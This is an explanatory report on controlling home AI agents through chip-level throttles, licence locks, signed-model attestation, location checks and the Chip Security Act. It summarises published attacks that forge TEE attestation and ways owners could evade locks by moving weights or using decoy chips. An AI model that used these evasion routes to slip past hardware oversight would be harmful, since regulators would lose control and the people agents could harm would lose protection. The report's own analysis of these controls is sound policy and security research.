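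The result changes if the throttle limits only one part of the chip. Writing speed depends mainly on how fast the GPU can fetch weights from memory, and at 30 tokens a second this model uses less than 2 percent of the GPU's arithmetic capacity. A throttle that cut only arithmetic to 1 percent would still allow about 18 tokens a second, so writing would take less than half a minute, although reading would take nine minutes. If the throttle limited only memory traffic, writing would still take 28 minutes. A regulator who wanted to slow home agents would therefore have to limit memory traffic or the whole chip. A limit of "1 percent of computing performance" could have very different effects depending on how the chipmaker implemented it.

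A fully throttled agent could still write about 26,000 tokens a day. It would be too slow for conversation, and many websites would log it out before it finished a form, but it could prepare a news brief overnight. It could also make a harmful payment in a few minutes. Throttling works best against harm that depends on speed or volume, such as a fraud that needs thousands of personal replies. It does much less against a single damaging act, and *Verification for International AI Governance* warns that even a small amount of model use might be enough for some dangerous acts.

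### What survives a halt, and what it interrupts

A halt stops only computation. The model's weights, the agent's memory and passwords, and any backups survive, so the owner can copy them to another computer and restart the agent there. A copy already running on another machine will continue uninterrupted.

Some proposals would make such copies harder to use. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) suggests tying licensed model weights to one device's security hardware, so that nobody could transfer them to another. *Verification for International AI Governance* describes a stricter version, mainly for weapons. The chip would sit in an enclosure whose exact physical properties supply the model's decryption key. Once someone installed the model, the device would blow fuses so that it could never accept another. The report calls the idea speculative and notes that it would rule out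 software updates. Neither proposal would affect open-weight models that people have already downloaded in unprotected form.

A halt also does not undo what the agent has already done. If the agent has sent a payment order, the bank will process it. If it has started an ordinary program that deletes files or sends messages, that program can keep running on the main processor while the GPU is locked. Someone using a chip lock as an emergency stop would have to act before the agent handed the job to another system or program.

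The halt might also come at a bad moment. If the GPU stops after the agent has sold shares to pay the deposit on a flat but before it has transferred the money, the owner no longer has the shares and may lose the flat. If an agent reminds an elderly woman to take her medicine and phones her daughter when she does not answer, a halt could prevent both. The lock has no information about deadlines or who depends on the machine, so it cannot time the halt safely.

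Owners could prepare for a routine expiry if the chip let ordinary software read the remaining allowance. The agent's gateway could then refuse to start a transfer that it might not finish, or warn a relative that the licence was about to expire. This would not work for a restart that erased the allowance. *Verification for International AI Governance* doubts that militaries or operators of critical infrastructure would tolerate automatic shutdowns. A household that relies on an agent for care has a similar reason to object, but much less power to refuse such controls.

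### Allowing only approved models and software

Consumer satellite-navigation receivers show how a halt can steer what people do with a device. According to *Verification for International AI Governance*, they must shut down above certain speeds or altitudes, which prevents anyone from using them to guide a missile. The rule does not affect ordinary uses such as hiking. It works because the receiver measures speed and altitude, whereas a GPU does not measure whether it is being used for fraud.

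A key holder could avoid this difficulty by controlling what runs on the chip rather than judging each errand. The chip would run only models or software that a trusted authority had signed, much as game consoles run only signed code. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a system in which a verifier approves every workload and chips need a valid signature for each one. They rate its feasibility as medium and expect it to take two to five years. They say the verifier might need substantial access to the algorithms, and that the limit could be very hard to enforce robustly on existing hardware.

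*Verification for International AI Governance* describes a more detailed version, called an inference plan. The plan could name the permitted model, the exact hardware it runs on, the topics it may discuss, the number of tokens it may produce and the rules for different users. An authority would check and sign the plan, and the hardware would stay locked until it received the signed copy. The authority would then decide much of the agent's behaviour, although the chip could enforce those decisions only by not running.

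To enforce even the simplest plan, the chip has to identify the model it is running. It can calculate a fingerprint, a short number derived from all the weights, and compare it with the approved one. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so an owner could evade a list of forbidden models by making a trivial change to a banned one. A list of permitted models would be more effective, but it would block every harmless adaptation until someone approved it.

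The check also has to remain valid after the model has loaded, because an owner might pass it with an approved model and then load a different one. *Verification for International AI Governance* suggests sending the machine surprise questions that it can answer in time only if the approved model is already in memory. A large model in a data centre may be spread across many chips, but a home agent's model usually fits on one GPU, so in this respect it would be easier to check.

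Even with an approved model, the owner would still control much of the agent. The model might refuse to write a threatening letter, but the owner writes its standing instructions, chooses its tools and decides whether the gateway carries out its tool calls. To steer the whole agent, the key holder would also have to approve the gateway and its skills, and the main processor would have to attest that it was running the approved versions. The owner could then no longer freely change the agent program, even though it is open source.

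An owner could also write a program that runs a language model while claiming to do something else, since games and video editors perform large amounts of arithmetic too. To prevent this, the authority could require approval for all software that uses the GPU, but that would turn a general-purpose graphics card into a closed device. Otherwise, it would have to rely on classifiers to detect unapproved programs that seem to be running a model, which would bring back the problems of disguise and false alarms.

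*Verification for International AI Governance* describes licences for specific models as speculative. Signed models and software are therefore a possible way to steer agents, but they require much more than the off-switch designs provide.

### Attaching conditions to the next licence

The key holder could also steer an agent, without further changes to the chip, by renewing the chip's licence only if the owner accepts certain conditions. Petrie and colleagues describe licences for very large training runs that a developer would receive only after passing an audit. They also consider measures against a particular person or device, based on conduct that the device cannot observe. They note that general rules limit arbitrary power over individuals because they apply to everyone.

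The key holder could set almost any condition on a home agent, such as requiring the owner to install a safety update, keep a log of payments, remove a tool or stop using the agent for political campaigning. Having the owner make the change avoids the difficulty of steering an agent from inside a GPU, since a person who understands the condition can rewrite the agent's instructions in a minute.

Companies already do something similar with models that run on their own servers. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, rates licensing individual deployments as currently deployable and finds it in four vendors' products. Google, for example, asks its cloud customers for explicit consent before they use some advanced models. A cloud company can enforce its terms by checking its own servers, but the key holder for a self-hosted agent would need evidence from the owner's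 machine.

Some conditions are much easier to check than others. Attestation could confirm that a machine runs a required version of the gateway. To check that an owner has stopped using the agent for fraud, the key holder would need evidence from victims, banks or the police, and would also have to connect the licence to a person. Petrie's main off-switch design makes that connection difficult because its requests contain only random numbers.

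### Whether conditional halting amounts to control

The best argument that the power to halt an agent is also a power to steer it starts from the owner's dependence. Someone who needs an agent every day will change how it behaves to avoid losing it, so the key holder can get compliance without ever refusing a licence. The threat is unusually easy to carry out. The key holder only has to decline to sign the next message, without visiting the house, seizing the computer or persuading a court to act. The key holder can add another condition at each renewal. After several years, an agent might follow a long list of rules that its owner never wanted, although the chip had only checked for permission. By this argument, the technical difference between halting and steering hardly matters to the owner.

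The opposing argument is that a threat works only if the person making it can check whether the owner complies. An owner could promise to stop using the agent for some purpose and carry on, because the activity at the chip would look the same. If the police found out by other means, they could use fines or a search warrant and would not need a lock in the chip. The key holder also cannot make the agent take a particular action at a particular moment. Refusing a licence might stop an agent from emptying a bank account, but it cannot make the agent return the money. An owner who can move the weights to an unlocked machine can also ignore the condition.

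The second argument is convincing for conditions about conduct, at least while nobody is reading the agent's messages, but much weaker for conditions about software. If attestation covered the model, the gateway and the tools, a key holder could require a version that blocked certain payments or reported certain requests. The owner would have to accept that version or run no agent on that machine. This would redirect the agent against the owner's will, so it would be an override even if the owner clicked to accept it.

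Such control would depend on attestation that the owner could not forge. If the owner forged it, the key holder would keep renewing the licence of an agent it could no longer steer.

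## Laboratory attacks on chip security

Researchers have forged attestation on server processors, in some cases with less than $1,000 of equipment. They attacked trusted execution environments (TEEs), protected areas of a processor where a program can run without the machine's operator being able to read or change it. A TEE encrypts the program's memory and attests, in a signed statement, to the software it has loaded. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that NVIDIA extends the same protection to its data-centre GPUs. A customer checks one signed statement from the Intel processor and another from the GPU, and the GPU releases the session keys only after the checks succeed. A key holder who wanted proof that a home machine was running an approved model would probably rely on such statements.

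### Reading secrets from the memory bus

A processor keeps most of its data in separate memory modules and sends and receives it over a set of wires called the memory bus. In September and October 2025, two groups of researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot.

In the WireTap attack, a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University targeted SGX, an Intel TEE, on servers with older DDR4 memory. The interposer only monitored the memory traffic. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that it cost less than $1,000 in second-hand electronics and that the team used it to extract the key that signs the processor's attestation. The work took less than 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by an employee of the blockchain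 company Ritual.

Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, gave researchers access to protected memory on both Intel and AMD servers. It used a board that cost less than 50 euros and altered the signals on the bus. KU Leuven says that the attack leaves no trace and that the makers cannot easily fix the weakness because it is in the hardware. A year earlier, the same team had broken AMD's protection with equipment that cost $10, SecurityWeek reported. Intel and AMD responded to that attack with software fixes, but Battering RAM gets around them.

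The Georgia Tech and Purdue team then attacked newer servers with DDR5 memory. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report that a hobbyist could build their equipment for less than $1,000 with tweezers, a simple soldering iron and an outdated signal analyser. Earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. They extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine whose security status was fully up to date, and recovered signing keys from a program running inside the TEE on an AMD machine. Both makers' memory encryption always turns identical data in the same place in memory into identical encrypted data, so an observer can recognise values without decrypting them.

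Reported times for TEE.fail range from three minutes (Schneier, 2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*) to about 15 minutes (the Ritual employee's review). Schneier adds that the attacker must also take control of the operating system. That is an obstacle for an intruder at a cloud company, but the owner of a home computer already has that control.

Neither Intel nor AMD thinks its product should have to withstand these attacks. Intel's security notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also indicated that it cannot update the memory encryption on existing processors, so servers already sold will stay vulnerable. The companies' position is reasonable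 for large data centres, where armed guards and biometric checks keep strangers away from the memory slots, but a home has no such protection.

The results apply only partly to home machines. All three attacks used memory modules that plug into slots, and none of them read a GPU's own memory. Designers could also avoid the weak encryption. Chuang and colleagues point out that SGX on personal computers used stronger encryption, which Intel gave up to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. A licence check involves protecting only a few keys and counters, so it could probably use the stronger encryption.

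### How far a stolen attestation key can spread

Once someone has extracted a private key, other people can use copies of it on any number of computers. Chuang and colleagues could sign false reports on any processor, for software with no TEE protection. One of their forged reports contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at Intel's highest trust level. An attacker who opened one server for 15 minutes could therefore supply forged reports to thousands of people with no hardware skills.

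Because the researchers could forge the Intel half of the evidence, they could present a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as if it came from theirs, without stealing a key from an NVIDIA chip. They then ran GPU workloads, including the front end of a language model, without TEE protection while passing NVIDIA's check. If a home system relied on the same two-part evidence, an owner might show the key holder an approved machine and run the agent on another.

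The key holder could limit the damage by rejecting any processor that appeared to be running in thousands of homes, since each Intel statement contains an identifier for the processor. A key that an owner had extracted and never shared would be much harder to spot. Chuang and colleagues report that some blockchain services have responded by checking that a machine is in a secure cloud data centre, or by accepting only listed processors in places known to be secure. A home computer could not pass either check. A regulator who copied these rules would have to ban attested agents from homes or accept weaker evidence from their owners.

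*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors that does not require opening the machine. The researchers ran their own code on the chip's security processor and then extracted the root seed, from which the chip derives its attestation key. A software attack could matter more to owners of home machines than an interposer because they can download it.

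Running unauthorised code on a security processor is also close to what an owner would need to do to remove a licence check from firmware. But Milan is not a GPU, and its flaws may not exist in NVIDIA's chips. Forging attestation would not by itself unlock a GPU, because the chip would still stop when its licence ran out. Attacks on attestation therefore weaken steering more than halting.

### Recognising a chip without a stored key

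An owner who can copy a chip's private key can similarly defeat a location check by leaving a decoy at the approved address to answer signals while the real chip moves elsewhere. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, distrust stored keys for this reason. They note that NVIDIA did not design its protections to withstand advanced physical attacks, and that an attacker might extract the keys with focused ion beams or laser scanning microscopes. These laboratory instruments are far more specialized than the equipment used for TEE.fail.

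The proposed alternative is to identify a GPU by tiny differences left by manufacturing. A program makes parts of the chip race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed differs between chips. The maker would record many such results before selling the chip. A server could later send the chip a starting number, called a seed, and compare the answer with the record. Using a new seed each time stops the owner from replaying an old answer.

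Tee and Happel tested this on 24 rented H200 GPUs with two seeds and ten runs per seed, for 480 runs in total. A single run identified the correct chip 98.8 percent of the time. Taking the better match from two runs raised accuracy to 100 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval starting at 98.5 percent. The result is promising, but a test of 24 chips is little evidence of how well the method would work on millions. Even if the single-run rate held, daily checks of a million home machines would misidentify about 12,000 each day, and a larger collection would probably contain more chips that resemble each other.

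The fingerprints would also have to survive temperature changes, transport and restarts, a question Tee and Happel leave for future work. Timing is another difficulty because each run takes about 2.9 seconds. An owner who made the chip finish 1 percent sooner would gain 29 milliseconds, enough for a signal at the speed of light to travel more than 4,000 kilometres and back. The owner could then move the chip a long way without its answers arriving late.

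Fingerprinting could still help a key holder refuse one person, which is hard under Petrie's main off-switch design. The key holder would need a factory record of fingerprints linked to sales records. Such a record would also make people easier to track, because GPU fingerprints work outside data centres. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) showed that a web page could use small variations between GPUs to tell apart personal computers and phones that other methods could not distinguish.

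### Petrie's threat model and the single owner

Petrie designed the embedded off-switch so that the chip would hold no secret to steal. An attacker who photographed every transistor would find only the public key, which cannot sign licences, and would have to alter the security blocks instead.

Disabling the security blocks with an ion beam would be slow. The circuits on the most advanced chips are smaller than most common ion-beam tools can resolve, and Petrie recommends placing the security transistors right beside the ones that do useful work, so that a careless edit ruins both. If an attacker had to disable just over half of 1,000 blocks and needed an hour for each, each chip would take about three weeks of continuous work. Ansari considers it a weakness that the blocks lie exposed across the chip with no tamper-proof boundary around them.

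The design's main security goal is to prevent unauthorised use of large numbers of chips, which Petrie puts at 10,000 or more. He is chiefly concerned with a secret project that has considerable hardware expertise and about $1 billion, enough to spend $100,000 on each of 10,000 chips. A more ambitious version of the goal covers states. Petrie did not set out to stop an owner from unlocking a single machine, so the lock could still meet its goal if someone with access to a chip laboratory freed one GPU and ran a fraudulent agent on it, even though it would not protect the agent's victims.

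Few owners would pay for weeks of laboratory work to unlock a home computer, so a lock built to resist a billion-dollar project would stop almost all of them. They would have to wait for someone to find a method that works on every chip of the same model. In one of several possibilities Petrie lists, a programmer finds a way to run a model using only parts of the chip that no block controls, and owners can then download the modified program. To prevent this, Petrie proposes auditing the chip's layout and putting several blocks on every path.

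A thief might also steal the key holder's private key and use it to sign unlimited licences. If the stolen key became public, owners could sign their own licences for as long as the chips lasted, because nobody can change the public key in the blocks. To reduce this risk, Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to sign together and using different keys for different batches of chips. For the backup designs that do store secrets on the chip, he recommends giving each block its own secret, so that reading one secret does not unlock the other blocks.

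Petrie also wants to prevent anyone from using the blocks to stop legitimate work. This would protect an owner against a hacker but not against the key holder.

Ansari suggests a more modest standard for governance hardware, that tampering should leave evidence rather than be impossible, and compares it to international nuclear inspections. This could work in a few hundred data centres that inspectors visit. But the key holder would not learn of a broken seal inside a home computer unless someone inspected it or the chip could report it.

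As of December 2026, there is no public evidence that anyone has built a permission lock into an AI chip and let outside researchers attack it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes chip licensing as a feature that manufacturers would have to add to future hardware, probably to comply with a regulation or treaty.

Researchers have attacked NVIDIA cards outside the data centre. University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* describes GPUBreach, a 2026 software attack that took over a computer through its RTX A6000 workstation card in under 20 seconds. NVIDIA indicated that it might update its security guidance. GPUBreach could give an intruder control that the owner already has. It does not show how hard it would be to remove a licence check from the same card.

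## Chip tracking in use and the bills behind it

Some data-centre operators already run software that reports which AI chips they have and where those chips are. By early December 2026, the US Congress was also close to requiring a location or inventory check on AI chips sent abroad. Both measures are meant to catch smugglers. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 of these chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025.

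Tracking alone gives nobody an override, because a chip that reports its location keeps working wherever it is. But a key holder would need some of the same things that tracking needs: chips that can identify themselves, servers that check on them, and a law or contract that requires owners to take part.

### Measuring distance by delay

Location verification usually relies on a landmark, a server at a known location. The landmark sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long the exchange took. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the landmark.

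The real distance is normally shorter. Cables rarely run in a straight line, routers delay the signal, and the chip takes time to compute its signature. Each millisecond lost in these ways adds 100 kilometres to the radius. The landmark can repeat the test and keep the fastest answer, and several landmarks can narrow the chip's possible location to the area where their circles overlap.

Suppose a company has permission to use a chip in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and a landmark in nearby Singapore gets an answer from it in 2 milliseconds. The chip must be within 200 kilometres of the landmark. If smugglers moved it to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, an answer through fibre would take at least 26 milliseconds. They could delay the answer further, but they could not make it arrive in 2 milliseconds. (Radio signals travel about 1.5 times as fast as light in fibre, so a regulator who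 feared a private radio link would use a radius of about 300 kilometres instead of 200.) A late answer could come from Shenzhen, or from Johor over a congested line.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), concludes that this method is much less precise than satellite navigation but harder to fake. A copied private key would still defeat it.

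The method is also cheap. IAPS estimated that a software version would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide, according to research cited in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* The same article quotes Petrie, a former Intel firmware engineer, who thought NVIDIA could add the function through a firmware update without much work. In September 2026, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Tracking AI Chips*. It found that such checks were the cheapest available way to verify location, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review's reporting.

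A home connection would make the location estimate less precise. Suppose the broadband line in a Brussels flat adds 15 milliseconds to every exchange. Even a measurement from a landmark in the same street would then show only that the chip was within 1,500 kilometres, an area that includes Madrid, Rome and Stockholm. This would be enough to rule out China, but not to identify the country or the person.

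### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA announced its tracking software in December 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026 as Fleet Intelligence. NVIDIA (2026) says the service helps companies with many GPUs find chips that are overheating, idle, faulty or badly configured. Most of the software has little to do with smuggling.

The operator installs a small monitoring program on each server that contains GPUs. (NVIDIA calls it an agent, but it is not an AI agent.) The program sends readings of the GPUs' power use, temperature, workload and errors to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs. The operator can see all its chips on one dashboard, grouped by site. NVIDIA has published the program's source code so that customers can check what it does. The software estimates a chip's location from these readings and network delays, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI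 GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

On newer chips the service also uses attestation, which checks the GPU's firmware against a list of approved versions to show whether anyone has altered it. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's new GPU Fleet Intelligence platform* notes that this works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The service also collects readings from the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but without attestation an operator can more easily falsify them.

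The program is read-only, and NVIDIA said when announcing it that it could not change a GPU's settings or operations. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, adds that NVIDIA could not use it to disable a chip found in a forbidden country. Jacobs also doubted that it would do much against smuggling, because operators could decline to install it.

NVIDIA has since made the software harder to decline. People who spoke to Bloomberg said the company first told cloud companies in Southeast Asia that they had to enrol to become official partners, a status that brings preferred access to its chips. Tom's Hardware reported that the software was still voluntary for everyone else at that stage, and that NVIDIA did not automatically receive location data from every customer who used it.

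On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA went further and announced that it would require some neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to use the software. They will use it to show US Commerce Department auditors which chips they have and where. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and that NVIDIA will also visit customers after delivery to check that the chips are still there. NVIDIA took about a year to turn an optional maintenance tool into a requirement for part of its market, and did so without waiting for a new law.

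It is not yet clear how strictly NVIDIA will apply the condition. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has not disclosed any penalties. It also has not given a start date or explained how it will verify locations during audits, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). An obvious penalty would be to sell the customer fewer chips in future, but the chips the customer already owned would keep running.

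The system also depends on data centre chips running almost continuously. If an operator sells a rack of GPUs to a smuggler, the operator has to explain why the chips stopped reporting. A home computer stops reporting whenever its owner switches it off, so a missed report would be little evidence of smuggling.

The monitoring program would be easy to run at home, since it uses less than 100 megabytes of memory and less than 1 percent of the processor's time, according to NVIDIA's documentation, *Fleet Intelligence Agent*. The owner could also easily delete it, because it is ordinary software on an operating system that the owner controls.

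### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon give this kind of tracking a legal basis. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The most detailed recent version is *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), an amendment of 28 June 2026 to the annual defence bill. In it, Huizenga, a Republican representative from Michigan, proposes that the Secretary of Commerce require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced AI chips that leave the United States or change hands abroad.

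The mechanism, which need not be inside the chip, has to show reliably whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip to a country of concern. The amendment accepts regular site inspections, sworn confirmation from a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for, delay checks with a landmark server, or any other method the Secretary considers convincing.

If the amendment became law at the end of December 2026, the Secretary would have to report to Congress by late July 2027, propose rules by late September and have a final rule in force by the end of 2027. The Secretary would also have to assess stronger mechanisms by the end of 2028 and again in each of the next three years, and could require them on exported chips within two years of each assessment.

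Several clauses exempt personal machines from the requirement. The amendment does not apply to chips inside the United States, or to products not designed or marketed for data centres. A desktop computer with a powerful AI chip is exempt if the computer itself is not a data-centre product. A DGX Spark in Ohio would therefore be exempt on both grounds, and one in Lyon would be exempt because it is not a data-centre product.

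Second-hand hardware is an odd exception. If a company in Lyon sold an old server GPU to a hobbyist, the chip would still be a data-centre product, and the sale could count as a transfer within a foreign country. The hobbyist might then have to prove where the chip was, though nobody could use that proof to switch the chip off.

Earlier versions were less careful about scope. Cotton's bill applied to chips in two export categories, 3A090 and 4A090, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. These categories also appear to include products that are not meant for data centres, since otherwise the later exemptions would have been unnecessary. The original bill could therefore have reached the most powerful gaming cards. By August 2025, Huizenga (2025), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, had drafted an exemption for chips not marketed for AI data centres. His draft and the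 2026 amendment differ in other ways too:

| Provision | August 2025 draft | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| What the mechanism must establish | Where the chip is | Whether anyone has illegally diverted it |
| Products outside data centres | Exempt if not marketed for AI data centres | Exempt if neither designed nor marketed for data centres |
| Chips inside the United States | No explicit exemption | Exempt |
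| Kill switches and geofencing | No duty to require them | No duty to require them |
| Location checks that need new hardware | No duty to require them | No duty to require them |
| Stronger mechanisms later | Secretary must require any that the assessment identifies | Secretary may require them on exported chips |

The last row matters most for someone who owns a chip at home. The 2025 draft required the Secretary to mandate improvements on "any covered integrated circuit product", without repeating that the product had to be going abroad. The 2026 wording makes that limit explicit.

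### Kill switches and the limits of the exemption

A kill switch lets someone disable a chip remotely, and geofencing stops a chip from working outside an approved area. The amendment mentions both as examples of mechanisms that might reduce what a chip can do. Under its wording, nothing in the section directs the Secretary to require such mechanisms. The Secretary therefore has no duty to require a kill switch, but this wording doesn't prohibit requiring one.

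The rest of the amendment leaves some room for argument. The Secretary must study ways to prevent the "unauthorized use" of chips, which is also the purpose of a chip licence, and may later require stronger mechanisms. The amendment also leaves the Secretary's other export powers intact, and a future Secretary could try to use them to make a lock a condition of an export licence.

On the other hand, the definition of a chip security mechanism is mostly about proving that a chip has not been diverted. A kill switch does not prove that, so a court might well decide that this law did not authorise one. The clause is good evidence that the sponsors did not want to create an override, but it does not permanently prevent one. These doubts concern data-centre chips abroad, and the exemptions for home products and for chips inside the United States would still apply.

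### Who would receive the location data

The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Act, argues that the Act would not amount to government surveillance. Companies would hold the location data and would inform the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The group also rejects comparisons with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for the US government to read people's messages. The comparison is indeed poor, since a delay check reveals nothing about what a chip is computing.

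But the group's account of who holds the data is too reassuring. Both of Huizenga's texts let the Secretary keep a record of covered chips, including each chip's location and current user. They also let the Secretary demand the information needed to maintain the record, and the 2026 text extends this demand to anyone involved in designing, making, selling or guarding an exported chip. Neither text requires the Secretary to do this, and the government might never build a complete register. If it did, it would have a list connecting chips to their users, which is one of the things a key holder needs to act against individuals, though the users listed would mostly be companies with data centres abroad.

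### Industry objections and the state of the bill

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, opposed the Act in March 2026, calling its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the Act, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA representatives had privately assured him the company could meet the requirements, Infobae reports. They never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not confirm it.

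Foster's story is hard to verify, but NVIDIA's actions since then make the objection less convincing. The company requires foreign customers to run location software, so it evidently thinks some form of tracking is feasible. The number of chips the software covers doesn't show whether it can withstand a skilled smuggler.

The other main objection is commercial. NVIDIA feared that foreign customers would lose trust in its chips, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman compares the Act to a 1998 law he voted for, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of the American rules. He fears that buyers of AI chips will avoid American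 products too, and points out that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

The satellite case is a fair warning of how buyers may react to a product with a foreign government's conditions attached. The Huawei figures are weaker evidence, because those sales grew before any tracking law existed and while the United States was restricting which chips China could buy. Buyers might also object far less to a location check than to a lock.

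The Act had not become law by 3 December 2026. The Senate's version of the defence bill already contained it in November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Citing unnamed sources, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed on 3 December to include the Act in the final bill. Congress still had to publish and pass that bill, though it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. The sources described the changes to the Act as minimal, so the exemptions in the June amendment will probably survive, but the final wording could differ.

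### Foster's plan for operating licences

The Act would let the US government discover that a chip was in the wrong country but not disable it. To close this gap, Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027, under which each advanced processor would need a licence to operate and would have to verify it before connecting, according to Infobae.

This is the closest any of the lawmakers involved has come to proposing the kind of lock Petrie designed. Unlike tracking, a licence could stop a smuggled chip from working even in a country where American inspectors cannot go.

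Foster has announced the plan but not yet introduced a bill, and the details that matter most to someone with an agent at home are undecided. "Advanced processors" could mean only data-centre chips, as in the current Act, or it could include a powerful gaming card. The licence might apply only to exports or to every chip sold in the United States. The meaning of "connecting" also matters. If a chip had to show its licence only when it joined a network, an owner could keep an agent running offline. If it had to do so every time it started, the owner would depend on the key holder for each start.

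Foster's announcement gives a permission lock a sponsor in Congress, but it is still a long way from a majority. The politics have become more favourable to him. His party will control the House from 3 January 2027, and he told MIT Technology Review that the recent smuggling scandal had increased support among his colleagues. But the current Act took more than a year and a half to get this far, and it gained exemptions along the way. A bill that let the government switch chips off would give the industry much more to object to, and it would also need the approval of the Senate and, in practice, the president.

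### China's questions to NVIDIA

China's cyber regulator objected to such controls before there was any sign that they existed. In the summer of 2025, it called NVIDIA to a meeting about the H20, a chip the company sold in China. According to a report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), the regulator complained that American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely. The quoted complaint does not name the experts or describe how the functions would work. NVIDIA replied that its chips did not have kill switches and should not have them (*Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, Export Compliance Daily, 2025).

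The accusation is poor evidence about the H20. American researchers had published designs for locks, and Congress was considering a tracking bill, but neither fact shows that the H20 contains a switch. NVIDIA's location software came out months later, and customers have to install it.

The episode is better evidence of how governments would respond to a real lock. A state that suspects a foreign override can investigate the maker, discourage purchases or support a domestic competitor. The regulator also did not distinguish tracking, which only reports on a chip, from remote shutdown, which stops it. NVIDIA may therefore lose some foreign trust even if it never builds anything stronger than Fleet Intelligence.

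A person running an agent at home could face the same problem on a smaller scale. If American law required a licence for every advanced NVIDIA chip, someone in Brazil or India would depend on a key holder subject to a foreign government. Their own government might protect them by banning the lock, or might demand its own key.

### What would have to change for a personal machine

The simplest change would be to widen the law's scope. The Secretary of Commerce can revise the list of products that the June amendment covers, but only to keep it limited to data-centre products. To include a graphics card in an American home, Congress would have to pass a new law or rewrite this one.

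Smuggling could give officials a reason to track gaming cards as well, if smugglers turned to them because only data-centre chips carried trackers. Tom's Hardware describes a study by the research group C4ADS that traced $13.4 million worth of NVIDIA hardware through regional trade routes. Some of that hardware used the AD102, the chip in the RTX 4090 gaming card and in several professional cards.

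Between May 2025 and June 2026 the sponsors narrowed which chips a control would cover, adding exemptions for products outside data centres and for chips inside the United States. This is evidence against the view that any chip control will spread into homes by itself. Within data centres, however, NVIDIA went from offering chip owners its software to requiring them to use it.

Even under a wider law, nobody would have an override until NVIDIA replaced its removable program with a licence check in the firmware. Fleet Intelligence would give NVIDIA some experience with attestation and with collecting reports from many machines, but it has no mechanism for halting a chip.

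Someone with a single graphics card would have little reason to install such an update, so it would be much easier to build the lock in at the factory and wait for people to replace their machines.

Governments can more easily control how people use AI through the companies that rent out computing power, because these companies know their customers and can close accounts without any new hardware. The Commerce Department's rule of November 2026 caps how much computing power Chinese firms can rent, as ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* explains. A similar rule could one day make it harder for the owner of a locked home machine to rent a substitute abroad.

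The register in the Chip Security Act would not help a key holder find one person's graphics card. People buy these cards in shops, receive them as presents and sell them to strangers, so tracking them would require owners to register each card, perhaps when they first switched it on, and update the register at every resale.

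## The history of locks on consoles, phones and graphics cards

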